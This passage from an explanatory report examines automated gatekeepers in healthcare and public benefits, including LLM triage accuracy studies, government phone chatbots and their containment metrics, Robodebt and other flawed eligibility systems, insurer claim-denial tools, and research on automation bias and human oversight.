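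Fraile Navarro and colleagues also gave the 60 original case descriptions to six other leading models and varied the required answer format. With the original instructions, the models under-triaged the four emergencies in 17% of responses. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's voice and let the models answer in prose, the rate rose to 50%. It fell to 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten messages with a single letter. Every prose answer counted as an error recommended same-day care. For ketoacidosis, for example, the models told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high.

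A consumer can follow that advice, but a gatekeeper has to decide where to send the patient. If it only books an appointment for the next day, the instruction to check ketones may be lost. A better gatekeeper would ask for the reading and wait for the answer. The original test did not let the model ask such questions, and the replication did not let patients answer them, so neither measured how well a model triages over a whole conversation.

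Forcing a model to choose a category is not reliably safer than letting it write freely. In a separate experiment with their own asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in only 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but in all 25 when it could write freely. Developers therefore need to test a gatekeeper in the exact form patients will use.

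Newer results also vary by model. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3% and Grok 4.1 13.3%, while over-triage ranged from 5.3% to 7.3%. In high-risk cases, under-triage rose to 8%, 16% and 22%. If those rates applied to the 200 urgent patients in the earlier example, the models would miss 16, 32 and 44, so the choice of model could matter as much as the threshold.

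A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to which cases it should pass to a human. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked each chatbot to rate its confidence. The chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time, so a rule that sent only low-confidence cases to a human would have caught none of them.

Judging triage bots fairly also requires knowing how often people make the same mistakes. Neither Ramaswamy and colleagues nor Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave their cases to the nurses or receptionists who sort patients by telephone, so their results do not show whether a bot would do worse than the person it replaced. Human judgment varies. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues had their physician take a second look at 15 disputed answers, the physician's own choice fell within the original study's accepted range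 in only six. However, these were deliberately difficult cases, and the three physicians who set that range had agreed closely with one another.

### What patients leave out

Patients often do not present the relevant facts as neatly as written test cases do. Bean and colleagues studied this problem in a randomized experiment published in 2026. They gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group did not.

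The models performed well when the researchers tested them alone, but people using them were no better than the control group at choosing where to go, and worse at identifying relevant conditions. According to *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, the study traced the gap to incomplete exchanges of information and users' difficulty applying the models' suggestions. The participants were acting out scenarios, so they could not feel the symptoms as real patients can.

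If a mandatory bot books the appointment, the patient no longer has to interpret a list of suggestions, so some of the errors that Bean and colleagues observed would disappear. But the bot would still act on incomplete information, and the patient would have less chance to overrule a bad result. Asking the right questions therefore matters more for a gatekeeper than for an optional adviser.

Google's clinic study offers some evidence that a language model can ask real patients good questions. Between April and November 2025, Brodeur and colleagues recruited patients with urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred completed a text conversation with the model, AMIE, up to five days before their visit, and the analysis covers the 98 who then saw a clinician. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient seemed to be in danger or distress.

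No conversation had to be stopped. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one, established from medical records eight weeks later, in 90% of cases, and had it at the top in 56%. Other physicians, who did not know which plans came from AMIE, rated its treatment plans about as safe and appropriate as those of the clinic's clinicians, but less practical and less cost-effective. The clinic did not use AMIE's plans to treat anyone.

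The study provides little evidence about missed emergencies. Clinic staff had already ruled out anyone who needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded patients with mental health complaints and those who could use only a cell phone. The supervising physicians corrected or added to as many as six conversations, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). Even without these exclusions, zero stops in 100 conversations would be consistent with a true stop rate of up to about 3%.

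AMIE also did not control access to care. Every patient already had an appointment, so no one could lose a visit because of an error in the chat. The researchers had to exclude two patients partway through because each wanted to discuss something other than the recorded reason for their visit. This matters for gatekeeper design because a scripted bot that based its questions on the recorded reason could have asked both patients about the wrong problem.

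### Advice that changes demand

A triage bot can also influence how much care people receive by favoring some kinds of care over others. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Directional AI Advice*, an experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. In June 2025, they offered a chatbot to randomly selected patients who had just booked an outpatient appointment. The main comparison covered 11,666 visits to doctors who saw both patients with access to the chatbot and patients without it.

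The chatbot favored tests over drugs. It recommended diagnostic tests without any warning in 94.5% of its mentions of them, but attached cautions to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of liability, since a harmful drug recommendation could expose a developer to a lawsuit, while patients and the health system pay for an unnecessary test.

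Caution about drugs can also be sound medical advice, especially in China, where doctors often prescribe too much. But when the researchers sent the same questions to six widely used models, between 10% and 56% of drug mentions were recommendations without a warning, depending on the model. Such a wide range suggests that developers' choices, as well as medical evidence, affect the advice.

Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which the hospital offered it, but offering it still changed their care. The share of visits that ended with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and the share that included a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Total spending did not change significantly. Weak evidence suggested that patients offered the chatbot were slightly less likely to return within two weeks, though this would not necessarily mean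 they had recovered.

Chen and colleagues estimate that, among patients who used the chatbot because of the offer, prescriptions fell by 27 percentage points and testing rose by 16. The effect of making the chatbot compulsory is hard to predict. If reluctant patients ignored it, prescriptions might fall by only about 4.6 points. If they responded as the volunteers did, the drop would be closer to 27.

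A health service could also influence demand on purpose. If it is short of appointments, it might prefer a bot that recommends pharmacists and self-care, and small changes to the bot's instructions could affect millions of requests. In the Chinese experiment, doctors limited the chatbot's influence. Its effects were concentrated among doctors who were open to patients' own research and largely absent among those who expected patients to follow orders. This check is missing when a triage bot sends a patient to a pharmacist or advises them to stay at home, because no doctor has seen the patient.

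## Automated intake and eligibility decisions in public agencies

People who claim public benefits may have to pass two automated gates. The contact gate, usually a phone or chat agent, is the one they must get through to reach the agency's staff. The decision gate is a system that decides claims or flags them as suspicious. People often have to return to the contact gate after a problem at the decision gate, because if their payments have stopped, they need to reach a person to find out why.

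### How a phone agent handles a call

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions puts about a million calls a month through an automated phone agent. According to *Conversational Platform*, the department's public record of the system, callers first say why they are calling. Software transcribes the answer and matches it to an "intent", such as changing an address or checking on a claim. The department built its list of intents from 80,000 callers' answers, recorded over one week. For some intents, the agent answers the question itself, for example by giving the date of the next payment. For others, it directs the caller to a website or transfers the call to an adviser.

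The software may transcribe a caller's words incorrectly, or transcribe them correctly and assign the wrong intent, the category of request used to choose a response. Someone who says "my payment is wrong" might then be told only when the next payment is due. The ministry reports 97% success in recognizing speech, but that figure doesn't measure how often the software assigns the right intent. Rare problems are the most likely to have no matching intent, since few callers will have raised them in the sample week.

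The ministry says that the agent makes no decisions. It says callers either choose to hang up after hearing about other options or go through to an adviser, and anyone who wants a human can have one. If this works in practice, callers must deal with the agent first but can ask for a human, which helps only those who know they can ask.

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's general chatbot, is still optional. The Government Digital Service, which built it, describes it as an additional way to find information. Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access* reports that it launched only in the government's phone app. The app needs a fairly recent device and has known problems for people who navigate with an external keyboard. These limits do little harm while people can still use the website or phone a department, but they would do much more if departments began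 requiring everyone to go through the chatbot. The Government Digital Service is already exploring how it could carry out simple transactions and hand users over to departments' staff.

### What the containment rate leaves out

The British ministry also reports a 9% increase in "deflection", which means moving callers to another channel, usually a cheaper digital one. Like deflection, the containment rate that many agencies track doesn't separate resolved problems from unresolved ones. It counts every contact that ends without a human, whether the bot solved the problem, the caller accepted a wrong answer, or the caller gave up.

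Suppose two bots each take 1,000 calls and transfer 600 to staff, so both have a containment rate of 40%. One solves the problem in 380 of the remaining 400 calls, while the other solves it in 200.

A worse service can have a higher containment rate. Suppose 100 people call and the bot can solve 60 of their problems. If it transfers the other 40 people immediately, the rate is 60%. If those 40 instead hang up in frustration twice and reach a person on their third call, the agency receives 180 calls and the bot contains 140 of them, or 78%, while still helping only 60 people.

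People can also leave a chatbot conversation satisfied without getting what they came for. Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits* describes Wanda, a virtual assistant for a New York program that provides food to mothers and young children. Nearly half of Wanda's users thought they were starting an application, but Wanda could not accept applications. An agency that counted these conversations as contained, meaning handled without staff, would have included families who had not yet applied.

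### Social Security's phone agent

The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays benefits to about 74 million people, put an AI agent on its national phone line in April 2025. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025) describes a chatbot with answers to 74 frequently asked questions.

According to KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*, John McGing, a former Social Security Administration employee in Maryland, called the agency to ask how to prevent overpayments to his son that the government might later reclaim. The bot kept giving stock answers, and pressing keys did nothing. He reached a person only after the bot seemed to malfunction.

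AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* describes about 25 test calls that the group, which advocates for older Americans, made to Social Security's phone bot. When a tester asked how to estimate a benefit, the bot recommended the website and asked how it could help. When the tester repeated the question, it recommended the online application, which it said also gives estimates. One legal aid client called about a disputed overpayment and heard about railroad pensions and domestic partnerships. The bot hung up on other clients after it registered their questions as answered. Kristen Dama, an attorney at the clients' legal aid organization, said the bot had improved dramatically since its launch, but that many of her clients have cognitive or mental health problems and need a trained person to help them explain what they want.

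Callers can try to get past the bot by saying "agent", but they may still struggle to reach the agency. Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in Alaska, needed to update her bank details and could not reach a person at either the national number or her local office. She says a callback she requested never came. Her payments had stopped, and the Anchorage office was a flight or a six-hour ferry trip away. A US senator's office eventually resolved the problem. Callers who do reach a person may still not get help. In NPR's *Your call to a local Social Security office may be picked up* (2025), employees said calls to local offices often went to staff elsewhere who had no authority over the caller's case.

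Marcela Escobar-Alava, the agency's chief information officer under President Biden, told KFF Health News that her team had worked on such a bot but wanted to clean up the policy information behind it before launching. She said the new administration chose to launch and fix problems later. For *In the last year, it's gotten a lot worse*, Savin, Freitag and Borus interviewed 52 specialists who help people claim disability benefits, and they recommend letting callers skip the bot for a traditional menu or live staff. The specialists' clients already needed help, so they probably struggle more than the average caller, but they are also among those who most need the service.

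### What the agency counts

In the year to September 2025, the national line received about 94 million calls. Automation handled 37% of them and employees 35%. Another 25% counted as abandoned, including callbacks that staff never made, and 3% got a busy signal.

A call counts as handled by automation if the system serves the caller without routing them to an employee. This indicates little about whether the answer was useful. The agency offers its survey only to callers who spoke to an employee, and 87% of those who responded said the agency had resolved their issue. It also reviews transcripts and collects comments on its website, but neither provides a comparable success rate for the bot.

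Until April 2025 the agency miscounted the calls its automated system handled. It counted responses rather than calls, so someone who asked two questions could count twice. Subtracting the first seven months from the annual total leaves about 10 million automated calls from May to September, after the agency corrected its method. In those months, 3.8 million callers hung up inside the automated system without completing anything, almost four for every ten calls it handled.

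The Social Security Administration nevertheless has reasons to present automation as a success. Its *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* lists serving more callers through self-service as a formal goal. In *SSA Commissioner Briefs Social Security Advisory Board on Major Customer Service Improvements*, the agency said that technology now allowed 90% of calls to be "resolved" through self-service or callbacks. That figure includes callbacks, which are only another way to reach an employee and might not resolve the caller's problem.

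Its most publicized measure, the average speed of answer, has a similar flaw. Anyone who accepts the first offer of a callback counts as having waited zero minutes. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) puts the average wait at 59 minutes for those who stayed on hold. In the year to September 2025, employees answered 9.3 million calls from people on hold and made 23.8 million callbacks, so the average should be roughly

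(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 0) / 33.1 ≈ 17 minutes,

close to the 15.9 minutes the agency reported. If callbacks count at their actual average wait of 109 minutes, the result is about 95 minutes. Waiting for a callback is less unpleasant than listening to hold music, but a caller with an urgent problem still has to wait.

Waits have since fallen, to 19 minutes on hold and 62 minutes for a callback by September 2025. Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) gives the agency's own figures, which put the average speed of answer at 5.6 minutes for the year to September 2026, against 28 minutes two years earlier, and the share of calls handled by call routing and voice automation at 40%. In April 2026 a group of Democratic senators reported waits more than ten times as long as those on the agency's website, according to Sainato's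 *Democrats say cuts to social security have caused ‘customer service chaos’* (2026).

Much of the improvement came from people rather than the bot. In July 2025 the agency began assigning about 1,000 local office employees a day to the national line, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 within a month. Figures from the Social Security Administration for October to April show how the work moved:

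| Calls served, October to April | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| By staff, national line | 17.5 million | 22.9 million |
| By staff, local offices | 15.3 million | 11.8 million |
| By automation, national line | 24.7 million | 13.2 million |
| By automation, local offices | 1.4 million | 5.7 million |

Staff answered about 6% more calls in total, but many of these calls had moved from local offices to the national line. The correction to the count explains at least some of the fall in calls handled by automation on that line. About 12 million calls to the national line, a quarter of those it received, still ended without help from staff or automation.

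Nextgov/FCW's *Senate Democrats push Social Security on employee reassignments to phone line* (2026) reports that the Social Security Administration put employees who normally process benefits on the phones after only hours of training, and that employees feared backlogs would grow. But according to the agency's figures, pending work at its processing centers has so far fallen, from 6.2 million items in April 2025 to 4.9 million a year later.

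The agency still has a good argument for automating simple requests. Its permanent staff fell from 56,645 in 2024 to 48,430 in April 2026. Callers can order a replacement Medicare card at any hour, and they spent an average of only 2.6 minutes in the automated system. Each request handled this way also shortens the queue for people with harder questions. ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026) reports that Commissioner Frank Bisignano told the Associated Press that callers can use the technology or talk to a person. Critics reply that the administration created part of the shortage by cutting staff. These points are compatible, but they don't establish how often the bot turns away someone it should have helped.

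### Robodebt's averaging error

A single bad rule in an agency's automated claims system can take money from hundreds of thousands of people. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits by comparing the earnings they had declared for each fortnight with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two did not match and the person did not provide payslips or other evidence, the software divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

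Take a woman who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives a benefit of A$530 for each of the other 13 fortnights. Under a simplified income test, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. She earned nothing while receiving the benefit, so she was entitled to all of it. The software would calculate:

- Average income: A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight
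- Benefit due: A$530 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$80 a fortnight
- Alleged debt: 13 × (A$530 − A$80) = A$5,850

The averaging formula assigned half of one claimant's wages to weeks when she had earned nothing, and she then had to find old payslips to prove the error. Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but people who claim unemployment benefits rarely do.

Australia's Federal Court later found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected roughly A$751 million. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded in a test case that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. It later refunded the money. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

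### Michigan and Arkansas

Michigan used a $47 million system called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment claims. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the software could spread them evenly over the weeks, so it sometimes wrongly appeared that people had worked while claiming benefits. MiDAS then sent them a questionnaire. If they did not reply within ten days, it could automatically classify their claims as fraud, with penalties of up to four times the disputed benefits.

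*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Michigan accused about 40,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2015, mostly without human review. It also reports that a later analysis found 93% of the fraud findings wrong. The 93% figure comes from a state review of about 22,000 fully automated cases, so it may not apply to every accusation. The state stopped making automatic fraud findings in 2015, after claimants sued, and later agreed to pay $20 million to more than 8,000 people.

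In 2016, Arkansas's Medicaid program, which covers people with low incomes, began using an algorithm to set weekly hours of home care for disabled people. Nurses had previously set the hours using their own judgment. Under the new system, they asked a long list of questions, and the software used about 60 of the answers to place each person in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Roughly 4,000 people, close to half of those in the home care program, lost hours, while others gained.

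Programming errors caused some of the cuts. The vendor had installed a version that ignored diabetes complications and had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. These errors became known only after recipients sued, because neither they nor their nurses could see how the software reached its results. In 2018 a state judge barred Arkansas from using the algorithm because the agency had adopted it without proper public notice. The state replaced it the following year.

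A system that only flags claims can do similar damage if the agency acts on the flag before investigating. During the pandemic, California stopped payment on 1.1 million unemployment claims that a vendor's software had identified as possibly fraudulent. Ho and colleagues report that 600,000 of them were legitimate. Since the flags were right at most about 45% of the time, the agency had good reason to investigate the claims but little reason to stop paying them first.

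### Eligibility checks in 2026

Newer systems do more of the work of deciding claims. According to Ho and colleagues, one state claimed that its system had "taught itself" all the state's eligibility rules and cleared a huge backlog in a month. Automation is safest where eligibility depends mostly on facts an agency already has on file, such as a person's age.

Starting in January 2027, a federal law passed in 2025 will require many adults on Medicaid to show that they work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month, or earn at least $580 a month, unless they are exempt. States must use data they already have to check this where possible, which could spare people a lot of paperwork. When Arkansas tried a work requirement in 2018, more than 18,000 people lost coverage within months, many of them because they had not reported their work or an exemption.

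State wage records usually show total pay for a quarter, so a program that divides that total evenly across months could repeat Robodebt's mistake. Suppose a waitress earns $1,500 in October and nothing in November or December. Her average is $500 a month, which fails the monthly income test in all three months, although she passed it in October. If her state requires only one qualifying month between renewals, she should keep her coverage. Self-employed people may not appear in employers' records at all. An agency can therefore approve someone automatically when the records show enough income, but when they don't, it should only ask for more information.

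In asylum and disability cases, agencies have mostly used AI to prepare the file and left the final decision to a human. Britain's Home Office tested a tool that summarizes asylum interviews. Its 2025 evaluation found that the tool saved officials 23 minutes per case, but the testers had to discard 9% of the summaries because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript. In the United States, the Social Security Administration uses AI to organize disability claimants' medical records, which can run to more than 1,000 pages, according to AARP. An official can check a claim in a summary against the page it cites, but has to read the original to notice that the summary left out a threat from the police or a failed back operation.

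Dama suggests using such tools to approve people who clearly qualify, and worries about an algorithm finding someone not disabled without human involvement. Restricting automated decisions to approvals would limit the harm from wrongful refusals, but it would not help claimants whose cases went to the slower queue because the software missed their strongest evidence.

### Civil servants and evaluation

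American law has tried to protect claimants partly by controlling who handles their cases. Rules dating from the New Deal reserve many benefit decisions for "merit staff", civil servants hired for ability rather than political connections. Ho and colleagues argue that these rules fit poorly with AI and have become contradictory. According to one government-commissioned study, the food stamp rules require a merit worker to make the final decision in every case, so software may only prepare it. More recent federal guidance on advanced automation hardly discusses that limit and instead emphasizes the requirement that states report major changes.

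States also have to decide claims on time. During the pandemic, unemployment claims rose to as much as 33 times their normal level in some states. One state estimated that it needed at least three times its staff, but its workforce grew by only 42%. For much of 2020, more than a third of applicants waited over a month for benefits. Agencies could either miss their deadlines or automate and risk violating the staffing rules. Many agencies chose to automate, usually with little testing.

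Civil servants can make bad decisions too. In 2023, agencies handled nearly half of food stamp denials improperly or without giving adequate notice. Ho and colleagues therefore want agencies to measure whether humans or machines make more errors, and argue that constitutional due process already implies a duty to do so.

A trial of unemployment chatbots in 26 states showed how little they had been tested. Only 14 gave a helpful answer when asked how to file a claim. Eight could explain which documents a person needs, and six gave a relevant answer about quitting for health reasons. New Jersey's bot answered the documents question with a notice that pandemic benefits had ended, which might lead someone to think no benefits were available. Georgia had said its bot identified requests correctly 99% of the time, but the bot could not answer the documents question.

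Five states used generative AI, and their bots did much better on these questions. Ho and colleagues then asked them 11 harder questions. Indiana's bot answered ten correctly, and South Dakota's answered three. Florida's bot gave the correct earnings formula, which required $4,500 in the example, but then answered that $7,000 was not enough. Eleven questions are too few to measure accuracy well. Even if they were a random sample of what claimants ask, Indiana's score would be consistent with a true accuracy from about 59% to nearly 100%.

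Ho and colleagues propose an "evidence-based adoption cycle" for chatbots, in which agencies use evaluation to guide how they introduce and use them. They cite the US tax agency, which evaluated its telephone help line as it added machine assistance, as evidence that a large agency with limited money can do this. Agencies would learn more from such tests than from a containment rate, because the tests check whether the answers are right.

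Evaluation cannot replace everything the staffing rules were meant to provide. A civil servant with job protection can object to an improper order, and a benchmark does not measure that. Testing also achieves little if officials are free to ignore the results. Testing Robodebt on a few hundred files with complete payslips would have exposed its averaging error before the first letter went out, but the Australian government went ahead with the method despite internal legal advice in 2014 that it was unlawful without a change in legislation.

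## What the human reviewer adds

Insurers and agencies usually answer criticism of their automated systems by saying that a person makes every decision to refuse. How much that person adds depends on what they see, how much time they have and what happens to them if they disagree with the software.

Suppose software recommends refusing 1,000 requests, and 130 of those refusals would be wrong, roughly the share that the inspector general's experts found in Medicare Advantage. A reviewer who always agrees leaves all 130 patients wrongly refused. A reviewer who catches half of the mistakes corrects 65, but if the same reviewer also reverses a tenth of the correct refusals, 87 people who do not qualify get approved. Total errors rise from 130 to 152, so adding a human reviewer does not necessarily make decisions more accurate. In this example, the review is worthwhile only if a wrongful refusal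 is at least a third worse than a wrongful approval, which is often true in medicine.

### Cigna's bulk refusals

In the fall of 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with persistent bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, called the test "not medically necessary" in a letter signed by one of its doctors. That doctor refused about 60,000 claims in one month, according to company records that ProPublica and the Capitol Forum described in 2023.

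Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepts for each diagnosis. Over two months in 2022, Cigna doctors used it to refuse more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, about the time most people take to read five words. Three doctors accounted for at least 264,000 of the refusals. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 refusals took about 10 seconds.

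The savings depended on this speed. Former executives said that refusing a claim could cost a few hundred dollars when a nurse and a doctor both reviewed it. Many of the tests cost no more than that, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay the claim. Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list after estimating in 2014 that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If each refusal had cost $200 to review, Cigna would have lost money by refusing.

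But more time does not guarantee a better decision. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside doctor ruled in his favor seven months after the test.

### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna says that PxDx speeds up payment for common, inexpensive services. In a statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), the company said that the review happens only after treatment, so it cannot deny anyone care, and that most patients pay nothing extra when Cigna refuses a claim. It also said that PxDx is not powered by AI or an algorithm, and it repeated in its formal answer to the lawsuit that PxDx is not an "algorithm" (Cigna, 2025). Whether PxDx counts as an algorithm matters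 little here, because a simple list can lead to as many refusals as a sophisticated model if doctors reject whatever it flags.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but does not give another. It says its doctors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information from the claim before approving a refusal.

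Even on this account, the doctors see little that the software has not already used. They can confirm that two codes do not match, but the reason a patient needed the test is usually in the medical record, which former employees say they never opened, and without it the doctors can make little use of their medical training.

Six patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their insurance policies said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors' use of PxDx met this promise. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), ruling that the policy did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He had to assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations were true,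 so he did not find that Cigna's doctors worked as fast as alleged.

Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. He let three plaintiffs continue to claim that Cigna had breached its fiduciary duty, which requires it to follow the plan's terms and act in members' interests. The other three could not pursue that claim because Cigna presented evidence that PxDx had not handled their cases, and they had no evidence to contradict it. Patients evidently find it hard to tell what kind of review an insurer gave them.

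One of the three remaining plaintiffs left the case in August 2026, according to the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, which may show how long its doctors spent on each claim. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed finishing their written arguments on class certification in March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027.

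### Staff targets at naviHealth

naviHealth's care coordinators follow patients through their stays, and its reviewers appear to have much more time and information than Cigna's. UnitedHealth Group says new medical directors receive eight to twelve weeks of training. The dispute is about whether these coordinators and medical directors were free to disagree with nH Predict's forecasts.

Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT obtained internal documents for a 2023 series that was a Pulitzer Prize finalist. The documents show that in 2022 naviHealth wanted case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the days nH Predict projected. In 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%.

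The company calculated this across all of a case manager's patients. If the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, together they could stay for no more than 101. If one of them caught pneumonia and needed ten extra days, the other nine would have to leave a total of nine days early.

A target this narrow would punish case managers for bad luck. Suppose the forecasts average 17 days and are right on average, but individual patients' needs typically differ from the forecast by eight days. Over 100 patients, the average stay would vary by about 0.8 days by chance, while a 1% target allows only 0.17 days. A case manager who judged every patient perfectly would miss the target about four times in ten.

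The 2023 target also counted patients who soon returned to hospital. Their short stays would apparently have made the target easier to meet, even though a quick return often means something has gone wrong.

Former employees told Ross and Herman they risked discipline if they missed the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her partly for missing it. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload. Another case manager usually had 27 patients and in one week had 40. In a 40-hour week, that leaves an hour to an hour and a half per patient to gather records, run the algorithm, attend meetings and talk to the family.

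A training document told staff that if a nurse said a patient was not safe to leave, they should point out that the algorithm had compared the patient with similar people and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company said this was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay, but it also made the algorithm's forecast the default and left the nurse to disprove it.

UnitedHealth denies that naviHealth gives employees incentives to use the tool to deny care. A spokesperson said the 1% target used company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to individual patients' care. The Lokken plaintiffs allege in the *Joint Status Report* (2025) that the physicians who sign refusals also had to follow the forecast, but the target Ross and Herman found was for case managers.

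The forecast could still influence physicians, or they could overlook the evidence against it. In 2021 staff complained about a physician who repeatedly rejected their recommendations for more care. A supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A naviHealth manager told Ross and Herman that the company did not know of such complaints and trains physicians to read all the documents.

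In another case, naviHealth's algorithm predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days in a nursing home. Two days before her insurer issued its refusal, a naviHealth medical director cited that number in arguing that she no longer qualified. Walter could not dress herself or push a walker without help, and a federal judge later ordered the insurer to pay. The case shows that a physician can use a forecast to argue against coverage. It does not disprove UnitedHealth's account of its own reviews, because it happened in 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, and Walter had a different insurer.

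### Automation bias

Reviewers may defer to software even when nobody pressures them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own knowledge or the available evidence is reason to reject it. The experiments below tested it in medical diagnosis, which is similar but not identical to reviewing treatment requests.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms. They provided a suggestion with each image, supposedly from an AI system, and deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

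| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

Explaining an AI model's suggestions may not help reviewers notice bad ones. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed 73% of cases correctly on their own. An ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding images that showed which parts of an X-ray had influenced the biased model recovered only 2.3 of those points, a difference small enough to be due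 to chance.

Training may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors worked through six cases with advice from a language model. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. This group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the loss there was about 28 points. Some of that loss may have come from lacking good advice rather than from following bad advice, because the comparison group had correct advice on every case.

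All three experiments used artificial cases with frequent errors. Real reviewers might be more careful because patients could suffer, or less careful because they have seen hundreds of correct recommendations in a row.

### When reviewers disagree

Caseworkers sometimes do better than these experiments suggest. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software gave each report a risk score. A technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could do this because they had other information, including what the caller had told them.

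Other professionals override algorithms and make things worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

The hotline workers and the best judges show that human review can improve decisions. But the results for most judges suggest that an institution needs to find out which reviewers improve decisions, and on what kinds of cases, rather than simply telling them all to disagree more often.

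### The critique of human oversight

Ben Green makes the best-known argument against relying on human review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 such policies. Green argues that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them, because they struggle to judge the quality of algorithmic advice and often defer to bad advice or override good advice. He also argues that the policies make flawed algorithms look safe. An agency can adopt a questionable system, promise that a person will supervise it, and blame that person when something goes wrong.

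Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review both before the agency went ahead.

In the Cigna case, a doctor's signature made a refusal look like a medical decision, although the doctor may have contributed almost nothing to it. But requiring a doctor's review can protect patients even when the doctor is no better than the software, because it makes refusals more expensive. Cigna used to pay many small claims because reviewing them cost too much. That protection disappeared when the company found a way to get a doctor's signature in about a second.

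Promises of human review also give patients something to enforce. In both the Cigna and Lokken suits, important surviving claims depend on written promises that medical professionals would make the decisions. A named doctor who could lose their license may also hesitate to sign an indefensible refusal, though the threat has little effect if nobody checks the doctor's work.

Green's criticism is therefore stronger against rules that require only a person's involvement than against rules that also require the institution to measure what that person contributes.

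### Conditions for a review that counts

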